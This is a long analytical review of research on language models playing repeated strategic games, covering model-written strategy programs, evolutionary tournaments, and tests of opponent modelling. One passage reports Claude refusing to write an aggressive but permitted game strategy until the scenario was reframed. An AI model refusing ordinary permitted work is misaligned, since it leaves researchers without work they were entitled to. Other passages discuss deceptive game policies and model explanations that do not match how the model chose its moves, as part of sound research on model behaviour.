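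| Inspection before play | Only by trying sample histories | People can read the code and run it |

Writing a strategy in advance takes far fewer model calls per move than asking the model to choose each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments required almost 32,000 separate model decisions. For each model and prompt style, Willis and colleagues had 75 programs play each other in matches of 1,000 rounds, and they repeated the tournament 20 times. Those programs made 111 million moves, and each took a few model calls to write.

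Repeating matches between programs takes little compute and removes most of the effect of luck within matches, but it doesn't show how much the programs would vary if the model wrote them again. Singh and colleagues repeated their matches because a prompted model's answers vary. The equivalent for programs would be to have the model write several complete sets of programs and compare them, which neither study did.

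The other main advantage is that researchers can inspect the programs. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ran each program on all 5,461 possible histories of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. They also note that a fixed program can still adapt during a game, except when play enters a situation that its rules don't cover.

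### How the researchers obtained the programs

In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues asked for strategies with one of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They used three styles of prompt:

- Default explained the game and asked for a strategy in words.
- Refine started the same way, then had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it.
- Prose described a situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and avoided the language of game theory. The model wrote a general plan, then learned the rules of the game and adapted the plan to them.

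Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of prompt and attitude. GPT-4o then translated all the strategies, including Claude's, into Python because the researchers did not want to measure coding ability. The researchers fixed bugs by hand where the intention was clear and otherwise replaced the strategy.

Cooperative and neutral programs tended to open with cooperation and then broadly follow Tit for Tat, while aggressive ones typically opened with defection. Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, which GPT-4o's did not. Claude also frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing their findings, but stopped refusing when the researchers moved the scenario to commercial engineering.

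### One program against Tit for Tat

Small details in the code can matter a lot. Willis and colleagues report that some of Claude's aggressive strategies check for several consecutive rounds of mutual defection and then try cooperating. The example below is based on that report but is not one of their programs.

Suppose a model writes: "Defect until both players have defected three times in a row. Then offer cooperation, and afterwards copy the opponent's last move." The description leaves open how long the offer should last. One programmer might make it one round and another might make it two. Against Tit for Tat, the two versions play as follows, with C for cooperation, D for defection and the program's move first:

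| Round | One-round offer | Program's points | Two-round offer | Program's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 5 | D, C | 5 |
| 2 | D, D | 1 | D, D | 1 |
| 3 | D, D | 1 | D, D | 1 |
| 4 | D, D | 1 | D, D | 1 |
| 5 | C, D | 0 | C, D | 0 |
| 6 | D, C | 5 | C, C | 3 |
| 7 | C, D | 0 | C, C | 3 |
| 8 | D, C | 5 | C, C | 3 |

Both programs gain by defecting against Tit for Tat in round 1, but this leads to mutual defection in rounds 2 to 4. In round 5, both programs cooperate, while Tit for Tat copies their defection from round 4. The program with a one-round offer copies that defection in round 6, just as Tit for Tat returns to cooperation, and the two alternate for the rest of the match. Because they no longer defect in the same round, the check for three mutual defections never triggers again. The program with a two-round offer cooperates in round 6 as well, and mutual cooperation lasts.

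Over 1,000 rounds, the one-round version scores 2,498 points and the two-round version scores 2,993. Cooperating from the start would have earned 3,000, so the opening defection makes little difference in a match this long if the program can restore cooperation afterward. The gap between the two versions comes from a detail that the strategy's author might never have considered.

### Which attitudes prevailed

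Willis and colleagues first measured how the attitudes did against each other. These are average points per round with the Default prompt:

| Author of the strategies | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.81 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 |

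GPT-4o's aggressive programs outscored their cooperative opponents, but scored less than cooperative programs scored against each other. Claude's aggressive programs barely outscored their cooperative opponents. Willis and colleagues conclude that Claude was worse than GPT-4o at writing effective aggressive strategies.

The researchers then simulated competition with a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. Twelve agents each have an attitude, and an agent draws a random program of that attitude for every match. The simulation repeats two steps:

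1. Every agent plays every other, and its total score becomes its fitness.
2. The simulation copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random.

A run ends when all twelve agents have the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to scores, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. The researchers ran the process 100 times from a balanced start of four agents per attitude, and 100 times from a start with eight aggressive agents and two agents with each of the other attitudes.

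From the balanced start, aggressive agents took over in 13% to 19% of runs with GPT-4o's programs and 4% to 16% with Claude's, compared with a starting share of 33%. For both models, cooperative agents won most often with the Default and Refine prompts, and neutral agents won most often with the Prose prompt.

The runs that start with eight aggressive agents show how much an agent's success depends on its opponents. In that population, an aggressive agent meets seven others like itself and four non-aggressive agents, while a cooperative agent meets eight aggressive opponents. With GPT-4o's Default programs, the published payoffs give both an average of 1.94 points a round. Neither has an advantage, and aggressive agents took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly their starting share of 67%. With Claude's programs, the same calculation gives an aggressive agent 1.51 points and a cooperative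 one 1.84, and aggressive agents took over in only 36% of runs.

In further matches, each player's move had a 10% chance of flipping. With the Default prompt, Claude's cooperative programs then averaged 2.07 points against each other, while GPT-4o's averaged 2.62. Two Tit for Tat players would average about 2.25 under the same noise, as the first section explained. Claude's programs therefore recovered from flipped moves less well than Tit for Tat would, and GPT-4o's recovered better. With the Prose prompt, Claude's average rose to 2.51.

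### Four newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extends the experiment to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preprint keeps the attitudes, prompt styles, payoffs and population sizes, but runs the Moran process 500 times per condition. Although it describes the protocol as identical, it makes one important change. Each company's own model now writes the code, whereas GPT-4o wrote all of it before.

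The table gives the percentage of runs without noise in which aggressive agents took over. They initially made up 33% of the balanced population and 67% of the other.

| Model | Balanced: Default | Balanced: Refine | Balanced: Prose | Aggressive majority: Default | Aggressive majority: Refine | Aggressive majority: Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 19 | 13 | 66 | 49 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 16 | 14 | 36 | 50 | 41 |
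| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 23 | 5 | 12 | 59 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 56 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 28 | 46 |

Aggressive agents fell short of their starting share in all 36 cases, so the earlier pattern clearly persisted. Zúñiga Bolívar's headline result, that cooperative agents won more often than aggressive or neutral agents in ten of the twelve balanced conditions, is weaker evidence. Four of those ten leads over neutral agents were only one or two percentage points, and only three were larger than chance would readily produce in 500 runs (own calculation). The distinction also means little when cooperative and neutral programs behave alike. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's Default programs, for example, the two cooperated in every round when they met.

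Similar results can come from quite different programs. The preprint finds Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost indistinguishable from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the balanced Default condition, but their aggressive programs cooperated at different rates. The older model's aggressive programs cooperated in 21% of rounds with each other and 15% with cooperative programs. The newer model's never cooperated with each other but did so in 30% of rounds with cooperative programs. The preprint nevertheless describes the newer model's aggressive programs as closely mirroring the older ones.

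Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that the company behind a model was the strongest correlate of the outcome. But with the balanced Default prompt, the only significant differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and each of the other three models, one of which was also made by Google. Changing the prompt could have a larger effect than changing the company. With an aggressive majority, moving from Default to Refine raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive share from 12% to 59%. By comparison, no two of the new models differed by more than 34 percentage points on the same prompt.

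Both studies treat it as a safety concern that Refine makes aggressive strategies more viable. But the payoffs suggest that a population of "aggressive" agents may be much less hostile after refinement than the label implies. Two aggressive programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 1.00 point each per round with the Default prompt, the payoff for permanent mutual defection, and 2.43 with Refine. Willis and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement in GPT-4o's aggressive programs to more cooperation.

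Noise helped aggressive agents in every balanced condition. With both noise and an aggressive majority, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. The takeover rate was above their 67% starting share for Gemini 2.5 Flash's Refine and Prose programs and slightly above it for Gemini 3.1 Pro's Prose programs, although the paper's text reports only two such cases.

The sets of programs are the weakest part of the evidence. Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set per condition and limits the conclusions to those sets. The 500 runs show how much the results vary by chance in the simulation, but not how much they would vary if the models wrote new programs. In the first version of the preprint, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets were incomplete, with 21 and 7 programs instead of 75. Completing them changed the lead in one case from the neutral programs to the cooperative ones.

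### Programs revised against past winners

Models in these two studies never saw how their programs performed. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, adds that feedback. A model writes a complete Python policy, which competes against a "Hall of Fame" of successful earlier policies. The model analyses the tournament results and writes improved variants, and the pool changes as better policies emerge. This process resembles the outer loops for Blotto, with programs in place of allocations.

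The study tested five models with several random seeds. According to its abstract, the models consistently found cooperative policies that outperformed standard reciprocity-based algorithms. They also produced deceptive policies that first disguise their intentions, then induce the opponent to cooperate, and finally defect to collect the payoff.

The first claim is plausible, since Tit for Tat scores less than it could against some opponents. It averages 2.25 points a round against a random player, while permanent defection averages 3. A program that reciprocates but defects when it detects random play can therefore beat Tit for Tat in a mixed pool. The abstract gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was or which opponents produced it.

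The gain from deception depends on the opponent. If a policy cooperates with Tit for Tat for many rounds and then defects for the last n, it earns 5 points in the first of those n rounds and 1 point in each of the others, or n + 4 in total. Continued cooperation would have earned 3n, so defecting gains 2 points if n is 1, breaks even if n is 2 and loses points if n is larger. Against an opponent that keeps cooperating, the same policy earns 5n. Large gains from deception are therefore evidence that the pool contained programs that were slow to retaliate.

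Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found little benefit from deception in a related experiment. Pairs of agents, all running Kimi K2, wrote programs for ten-round matches and could revise them nine times. Before each revision, an agent saw its opponent's previous code, and the programs could also read each other's code during play. Some agents had instructions to mislead their opponents where it helped. These agents attempted exploitation most often but did not substantially outperform their opponents.

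The programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler with each revision, as agents stopped analysing their opponent's code and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the programs generally grew more complex. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that training data contains many examples of Tit for Tat but no comparable ready-made strategy for the coin game.

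Researchers have also built such loops for other games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has models write programs that play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) has a model revise a program until it wins more than 60% of its matches against a pool of earlier programs.

### Recall, coding skill or strategic thought

A good program, like a prompted model's moves, may come from memory of Tit for Tat instead of strategic reasoning. Writing one also takes coding skill. Recall certainly plays a part, since Willis and colleagues found that even the Prose prompt, which avoided game theory, led to game-theoretic strategies. The models appeared to recognise the structure of the situation and apply what they had learned about it.

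Coding skill is easier to isolate, because one model can write all the code, as in the 2025 study. This removes differences in coding between the models under comparison. The 2026 extension did not include this control, so a difference between Gemini and Claude could come from their strategies or from the translation of those strategies into Python. The example with one-round and two-round offers shows how much a translation can matter.

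Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models understand strategic code or merely recognise familiar names. They collected 239 scripted strategies and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. They repeated the test after removing comments and class names, and again after replacing nearly all names with meaningless strings. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code and 84.2% with the meaningless names, so it evidently didn't depend on labels such as "TitForTat". However, a short program like Tit for Tat may be recognisable from its structure alone, and tracing someone else's program is a different task from inventing a good one.

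Scripted baselines help narrow down the explanation. Willis and colleagues entered agents of each attitude in a tournament with 11 scripts, including Tit for Tat and Random, and repeated it 200 times. Cooperative and neutral agents did well and aggressive ones did poorly. But a program that only matches Tit for Tat is no evidence of anything beyond recall. The software library used for these tournaments now contains more than 250 strategies, according to *A new preprint* (2025), so harder comparisons are available.

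The choice of opponents matters as much as the number of opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that MLGym, a benchmark for AI research agents, has models write code for both the prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto, but only against opponents that move at random. Against such opponents, the best program for the prisoner's dilemma always defects, so a model can succeed without reasoning about how an opponent will react.

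A better test would change the game so that Tit for Tat, the famous answer, is wrong. If each round had a 75% chance of being the last, a model that understood the incentives would write a program that defects, while one that relied on memory might still write Tit for Tat. Both Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar kept the standard payoffs and 1,000 rounds throughout, so a model could submit a good strategy by copying Tit for Tat, whether or not it understood the incentives.

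The claim that models are biased toward cooperation has the same problem. Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to follow human values may have made them inclined to cooperate even when asked to be neutral. But a neutral player who only wants points also has good reason to reciprocate in a 1,000-round match. Changing the game so that cooperation no longer earns more points would help here too, because a bias should persist after the change.

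### The same model both ways

No published study appears to have tested one model on the same game both by prompting it to play and by having it write a program that plays. Two models have each been tested both ways in separate studies, but the results are only loosely comparable.

GPT-4o played like Grim Trigger when Pal and colleagues asked it for single moves, but the cooperative and neutral programs it wrote in another study broadly followed Tit for Tat, which forgives. GPT-4o may forgive more readily when it writes a program, or differences between the two studies' prompts may explain the result.

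The other is Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zúñiga Bolívar sees the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support for a pattern by company, in which Gemini models are aggressive and OpenAI's are cooperative. The two studies' results don't match closely. As a prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected far more than its OpenAI rival only when games were very short. The programs played very long games, and with the Default prompt, aggressive agents took over equally rarely for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. The studies also measured different things. A prompted model's cooperation rate describes its own choices, while the Moran results describe how well programs did after the researchers had told the model which attitude to adopt.

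Researchers could compare a model's program directly with its round-by-round choices by asking it to write the program, then showing it every possible history of up to three rounds and asking for its next move. There are only 85 such histories, counting the empty one before the first round, so the test would be small. The answers would show where the model departs from its program, and repeating both steps would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

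## What counts as evidence of opponent modelling

A player models an opponent when it forms a belief about how the opponent decides and uses that belief to choose its own moves. A good score is weak evidence of opponent modelling, because much simpler players can earn the same score. Researchers have therefore read language models' written reasons, switched opponents' strategies mid-game, and asked models to predict the opponent's moves before making their own. The results suggest that a language model can be able to predict an opponent but not play well against it, or the reverse. No published experiment appears to have shown that a language model uses its predictions to choose its moves in Colonel Blotto or the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

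### Reacting, identifying and predicting

Suppose an opponent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma has played C, D, C, D, C, where C is cooperation and D is defection. A player can use this history in three ways:

- React to the last move. Tit for Tat copies the final C and needs no belief about the opponent.
- Identify the opponent's type. A player might notice that the opponent alternates.
- Predict what the opponent will do and play the best response. The next move should be D, and the alternation should continue whatever the player does, so the best plan is to defect in every round.

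Against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, copying the last move averages 2.5 points a round and always defecting averages 3, so the score distinguishes a player that only reacts from one that has worked out the pattern. The score against Tit for Tat doesn't distinguish the two, as the first section explained.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a useful prediction has to cover later rounds, for example whether the opponent will retaliate after a defection. Predicting only the opponent's next move doesn't help, because defection earns more in the current round whatever the opponent does. In rock, paper, scissors, by contrast, a player who knows the opponent's next move knows the best reply.

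In one match from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, a Gemini model wrote that its opponent was alternating, predicted a defection, and defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this "a terrific illustration of reasoning in action". Gemini was right about both the pattern and the next move, but it had already defected in the previous five rounds and wrote in the same passage that defecting was better whatever the opponent did, so the prediction made no difference to its move.

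### Why steady cooperation reveals so little

As with the Bayesian script's opponents, a permanent cooperator, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger look identical until the other player defects. A player who began by thinking the three equally likely should therefore still think so after ten rounds of mutual cooperation. One way to tell them apart is to play C, D, C, C:

| Opponent | Its four moves | Player's points | Points from steady cooperation | Expected gain or loss over the whole game |
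|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cooperator | C, C, C, C | 14 | 12 | +16.6 |
| Tit for Tat | C, C, D, C | 11 | 12 | −0.7 |
| Grim Trigger | C, C, D, D | 8 | 12 | −17.7 |

The opponent's third move distinguishes the permanent cooperator from Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger, and its fourth move distinguishes those two from each other. The last column compares this plan with cooperating from round 2 onwards, if the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round. It assumes that from round 5 the player makes the best response, which is to cooperate with Tit for Tat and defect against the permanent cooperator and Grim Trigger.

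Testing an opponent by defecting loses few points against Tit for Tat but a great many against Grim Trigger. It raises a player's average score only if permanent cooperators are somewhat more common than Grim Triggers, so a careful player might well avoid it.

A model that never defects therefore gives no evidence that it can tell these opponents apart. Its moves are the same whether it weighed the risk of defecting and decided against it or never considered the question. When Pal and colleagues had five models play each other in games of at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout, so those games don't show whether any model had recognised its partner's strategy.

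### What models write about their opponents

A model's written reasons could be evidence of opponent modelling, because they may include beliefs that its moves don't reveal. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected 31,949 written reasons, one for every move. They had two models, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, classify each reason in a random 10% sample, including whether the player had stated a hypothesis about the opponent's type.

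The two coders gave the same answer for 86.6% of the reasons. This sounds high, but both coders said yes most of the time and would often have agreed by chance. Gemini found opponent modelling in 73.0% of the reasons and Claude in 85.5%. Two coders who said yes at those rates at random would agree 0.730 × 0.855 + 0.270 × 0.145 = 66.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

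(0.866 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.60.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as moderate agreement. They looked at a sample of the 424 disagreements and found that the coders had used different definitions. Gemini said yes only if the player stated an explicit hypothesis, such as that the opponent seemed to be playing Tit for Tat. Claude also said yes if the player had only responded to the opponent's past moves, as in "since they have cooperated, I will...". The two rates imply that Claude said yes and Gemini said no in roughly 410 of the 424 cases, so almost all the disagreement was about whether a reaction counts as opponent modelling.

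Even Gemini's 73% may overestimate how often the players identified a type. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that the opponent modelling in the players' reasons ranged from "they defected, so I will defect" to naming a strategy. The first describes Tit for Tat's own rule.

The coding also depends on how much history a player has. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three quarters of all rounds were first rounds, when players had no earlier moves from which to identify their opponent. Of Gemini's 147 sampled reasons in that tournament, 103 contained no opponent modelling. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as further evidence of strategic thinking, since an opponent's character matters less in a short game, but it may also reflect the lack of history.

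### Whether the reasons drive the moves

A stated belief is evidence of opponent modelling only if it affects the choice. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that it does, and call the written reason "the decision-making process made visible". Part of their case is that each model wrote its reason before its move, in a single answer. A language model generates each word from the text before it, so the reason could have influenced the move. However, the model was also given the match history, which could have made a particular move likely before the model wrote anything.

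Another possible sign of opponent modelling is a correlation between the reasons models give and the moves they make. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2% of the time if their reason included opponent modelling and never if it did not. For Gemini, the figures were 96.6% and 84.9%. The difference is much larger for OpenAI, but its 0% figure is based on only about 23 reasons.

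The history of play could have shaped both the model's stated reason and its move. If an opponent defects once after a long spell of cooperation, a model inclined to forgive may write about trust, while one inclined to retaliate may write about the opponent's pattern of behaviour. Opponent modelling would then correlate with retaliation even if the writing had no effect on the move.

OpenAI's models cooperated in all 105 sampled cases where the coders agreed that the model's reason contained no opponent modelling. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a sign that the models cooperate by default, and do so less when they think about the opponent. But many of the 105 cases were probably first moves, when the models had no opponent behaviour to discuss and usually cooperated anyway.

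A third argument is that opponent modelling became less common after a defection, which Payne and Alloui-Cros think would not happen if models made up their reasons after choosing a move. It fell from 78.5% to 70.2% for Gemini and from 87.1% to 84.6% for OpenAI's models, although the paper's text describes OpenAI's fall as the larger one. OpenAI's fall is small enough to be chance. Gemini's is probably real, but a model that made up its reasons after choosing a move would also write different things about different histories of play.

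The most persuasive evidence comes from mistakes in the models' stated reasoning. Gemini almost always defected in the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. But it once calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, which would have been correct for a 25% chance, and cooperated to build a long relationship. In another match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had cooperated in all four rounds so far, and cooperated again, although its opponent had just defected. Both moves fit the mistaken reasoning better than the real situation, as we would expect if the reasoning had driven them.

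However, these are a few examples from thousands, and there are counterexamples. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o-mini correctly stated the chance of the game ending, but gave it no weight and cooperated to foster trust in case the game continued. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on GPT-4 that also found that models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers.

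The reasons a model gives probably influence some of its moves, but a correlation can't show how many. Researchers could find out by keeping the match history fixed, editing the reason so that it names a different type of opponent, and letting the model complete its answer. If the move rarely changes, the reason has little effect on it.

### Opponents that change strategy mid-game

Researchers can test for opponent modelling without trusting a model's explanations by changing its opponent. Singh and colleagues replaced one scripted strategy with another mid-game and measured how many rounds a player took to recover. They also gave ten people the same task.

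| Player and opponent | Rounds to recover | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Models, one switch | 3.7 | 66.8% |
| People, one switch | 5.4 | 62.3% |
| Models, no switch | 2.1 | 81.4% |
| People, no switch | 3.2 | 78.5% |

According to these figures, the models adapted faster than people, but the paper's introduction lists slower adaptation by the models among the main findings. The text also says that people cooperated more after the switch, although the table shows them cooperating less. It is unclear what a player was recovering from when the opponent never changed.

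Recovery in the cooperation rate is a questionable measure of opponent modelling. When the opponent switched from cooperation to defection, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. If the opponent defected in every round after the switch, returning to cooperation was a mistake, and the best players' cooperation rate would not have recovered.

Even with a clearer measure, a fast response to an opponent that switches to defection would not be evidence that a player has beliefs about its opponent, because Tit for Tat has no beliefs and responds after one round. A better test would use a switch that requires more than copying, such as from Tit for Tat to Random. The player would then do best to recognise that its moves no longer influence the opponent and to defect every round.

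### Predicting without acting on the prediction

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*), Akata, Schulz and colleagues asked GPT-4 what its opponent would do. They had it play ten-round games without explaining its choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, one scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

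This could mean that GPT-4 did not detect that the opponent had become cooperative. To test this, Akata and colleagues told it in advance exactly what the opponent would do. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which is the best response to an opponent who will cooperate regardless. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3. Information about the opponent changed GPT-4's play, but the researchers had supplied that information.

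Akata and colleagues' more revealing test used the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. A scripted partner alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4's best response was to alternate with it, but GPT-4 mostly stuck to its own preferred option. Yet when asked to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it observed the same game as an outsider.

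GPT-4 could predict the pattern but did not use the prediction. Asking for a prediction before each choice fixed this, and GPT-4 began to alternate in round 6. This is good evidence that predictions can change play if a model has to write them down, but asking for them also alters the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

Riemer and colleagues tested how well several open models predicted a partner's moves and how well they played against that partner, and found that a model can predict accurately and still play poorly. In rock, paper, scissors, each model faced a partner that chose the same option 100 times in a row. Llama-2-70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time but earned 0.97 points a round less than the best possible play, almost the same as the 1-point shortfall expected from random play. A simple learning program fell short by only 0.08.

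A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, had the reverse problem. It fell short by only 0.07 points a round against the same kind of partner, but it predicted only 63.7% of the moves correctly. It evidently did not rely on its stated predictions to choose the winning reply.

Riemer and colleagues also used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with larger payoffs than the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. A partner that always makes the same move is a poor test in this game, because always defecting is the best response whichever move the partner repeats, so no prediction is needed. Their partners in the style of Tit for Tat are more informative. The DeepSeek model predicted 88.9% of these partners' moves but scored 4.8 points a round less than the best possible play, while the learning program scored only 0.25 less. A model can therefore be good at predicting Tit for Tat's next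 move without using the fact that this move depends on the model's own.

### Hidden opponents with known beliefs

The models in those two studies are old, but *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found a similar gap. Models played 50-round games of hide-and-seek against scripted opponents, with each player picking one of two options per round. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scores are the reverse. The opponents learned from the model's moves, and some also took into account how the model was learning from theirs. Because the researchers had programmed the opponents, they knew the exact probability of each opponent's move and could check a model's forecasts against it.

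GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about its opponent than at finding it. With no description of the opponent, it chose the best available action in 66.7% of 54 test decisions. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs, this rose to 96.3%. But in a separate test, GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%, and asking for these estimates did not reliably improve its forecasts. The 54 decisions came from only six matches, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

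Xie and colleagues' experiments with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, show that a payoff can rise without better predictions. After they trained the model on examples of good moves, it earned more against the most sophisticated opponent in its training, both as hider and as seeker. But in tests on recorded matches, its forecasts of the opponent's moves were still much worse than always answering 50%.

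A model that forecasts poorly may still have the relevant information. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models as they played a form of poker, a game of hidden identities and repeated games. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tools for estimating a quantity from a model's internal activity. In four of five comparisons, the probes recovered facts about the game, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card, more accurately than the models could state them.

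Probes also have a weakness, because they might do the inference themselves instead of detecting the model's. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training equally simple predictors on the raw game history. These predicted the opponent's average behaviour nearly as well as the probes did, so the probes' success there is weak evidence of opponent modelling. But they performed close to chance when predicting the opponent's type, which suggests that the models had done some of that inference.

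They also calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of games by acting optimally on the information the probes recovered. The models evidently had useful information about their opponents that neither their words nor their moves fully reflected. An accurate elicited prediction is therefore stronger evidence for opponent modelling than an inaccurate one is against it.

### Estimates of reasoning depth

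Other studies use games with no earlier rounds to estimate how many steps ahead a model reasons. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested six models on three such games, collecting 100 independent answers per model in each condition. In the best known game, 11 players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

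In level-k reasoning, if level-0 players choose at random and average 50, level-1 players choose two-thirds of that, or about 33, level-2 players about 22, and level-3 players about 15, with higher levels approaching 0, the Nash equilibrium. Kader and Lee estimated which mixture of levels best explained each model's answers.

They also fitted a cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels, not only the level directly below. If players reason 1.5 steps on average, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to reason one step. The player therefore expects the others to average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses two-thirds of that, about 27.

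The three models trained to reason before answering reasoned at least one to two levels deeper on average than the three standard ones. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet also reasoned more deeply than typical human subjects. All six models had first answered questions about the rules correctly and chosen a suitable number when told what the others would play, so the standard models' shallower answers probably didn't come from misunderstanding the game.

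A player can reason at a deeper level without modelling its opponents better. Suppose players try to guess two-thirds of the group's average. If the other ten players average 30, the target is just under 20, so a level-2 answer of 22 is close, while the equilibrium answer of 0 is far off. A player who understood that group would stop after two steps. A player who chooses 0 either believes that everyone else reasons without limit or remembers the textbook solution. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) explicitly separates models that compute a level of reasoning from those that retrieve one suited to a familiar kind of game.

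Kader and Lee found that models moved towards deeper reasoning over ten rounds with feedback, and that reasoning models did so faster. But a player can produce the same movement by multiplying the previous round's average by two thirds each time, without considering how anyone else thinks.

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) compared 22 models across a wider range of games. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had the greatest reasoning depth, but longer written reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. Some models reasoned from beliefs about the other player, while others used a maximin approach, which picks the option with the best worst case. A maximin player can reason correctly and at length without considering what this particular opponent is likely to do.

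Jia and colleagues also found that assigning a model a persona could change its results. GPT-4o, for example, did better when told to answer as a woman. A persona contains no information about the opponent, so an estimate of reasoning depth describes a model under one prompt, not a fixed property of it.

### Beliefs about a whole pool in Colonel Blotto

A one-shot Blotto tournament is closer to these number games than to the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The player has no last move to copy and no individual opponent to identify, so it needs a belief about the whole pool. The best response to that pool can differ from a good response to its most typical member.

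Suppose that in the small game with 8 units and three fields, 60% of the pool submits (3,3,2) and 40% submits (0,5,3). A player who thinks only of the more common entry might choose (4,4,0), which beats it by two fields to one. This wins 60% of matches and loses the rest. A player who considers both entries can choose (4,0,4), which beats each of them.

A player's allocation in Colonel Blotto is weak evidence of what it believes about its opponent. The allocation (4,0,4) is a best response to (3,3,2), to (0,5,3), and to any mixture of the two, so a player could have chosen it while expecting any of these, or by luck. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has the same identification problem, but a Blotto player cannot test the opponent first.

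Researchers can learn more by varying the pool, for example by telling a model that most entrants are beginners who favour even splits, then repeating the task with a pool of experienced players. A model that uses its beliefs about the pool should change its allocation in a way that improves its score. A failure to change would be harder to interpret, since most people in the human tournament also changed their entries little between pools. Asking the model to forecast what share of the pool will leave at least one field empty would also help.

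### A test that would establish the ability

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a convincing test would combine hidden opponent types, elicited predictions and a score against the computed best response. The three opponents from the probing example are enough to show how it could work, with a 10% chance of the game ending after each round:

1. A program secretly draws the opponent's type for each match. The model knows the proportions in the pool but not the draw. In one pool, half of the opponents are permanent cooperators, a quarter play Tit for Tat and a quarter play Grim Trigger. In the other pool, the shares are 10%, 45% and 45%.
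2. Before some moves, the program asks how likely each type is and how likely the opponent is to cooperate in the next round if the model defects now. After mutual cooperation, the correct answer to the second question is 50% in the first pool and 10% in the second.
3. The program calculates the best possible plan for each pool, the best plan given the model's stated beliefs, and what the model actually earned.

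Playing C, D, C, C and then the best response gains about 3.7 points over steady cooperation in the first pool and loses about 6.6 in the second. An agent that models its opponents should therefore defect early in the first pool and cooperate throughout in the second. An agent that plays the same way in both is not using information about the pool.

The calculated scores would also show where a weak model goes wrong. If the best plan for its stated beliefs would have earned much less than the best possible plan, its beliefs were poor. If the model scored much less than the best plan for its beliefs would have earned, it failed to act on them. Riemer and colleagues used a similar comparison, but their partners were mostly too simple to require testing.

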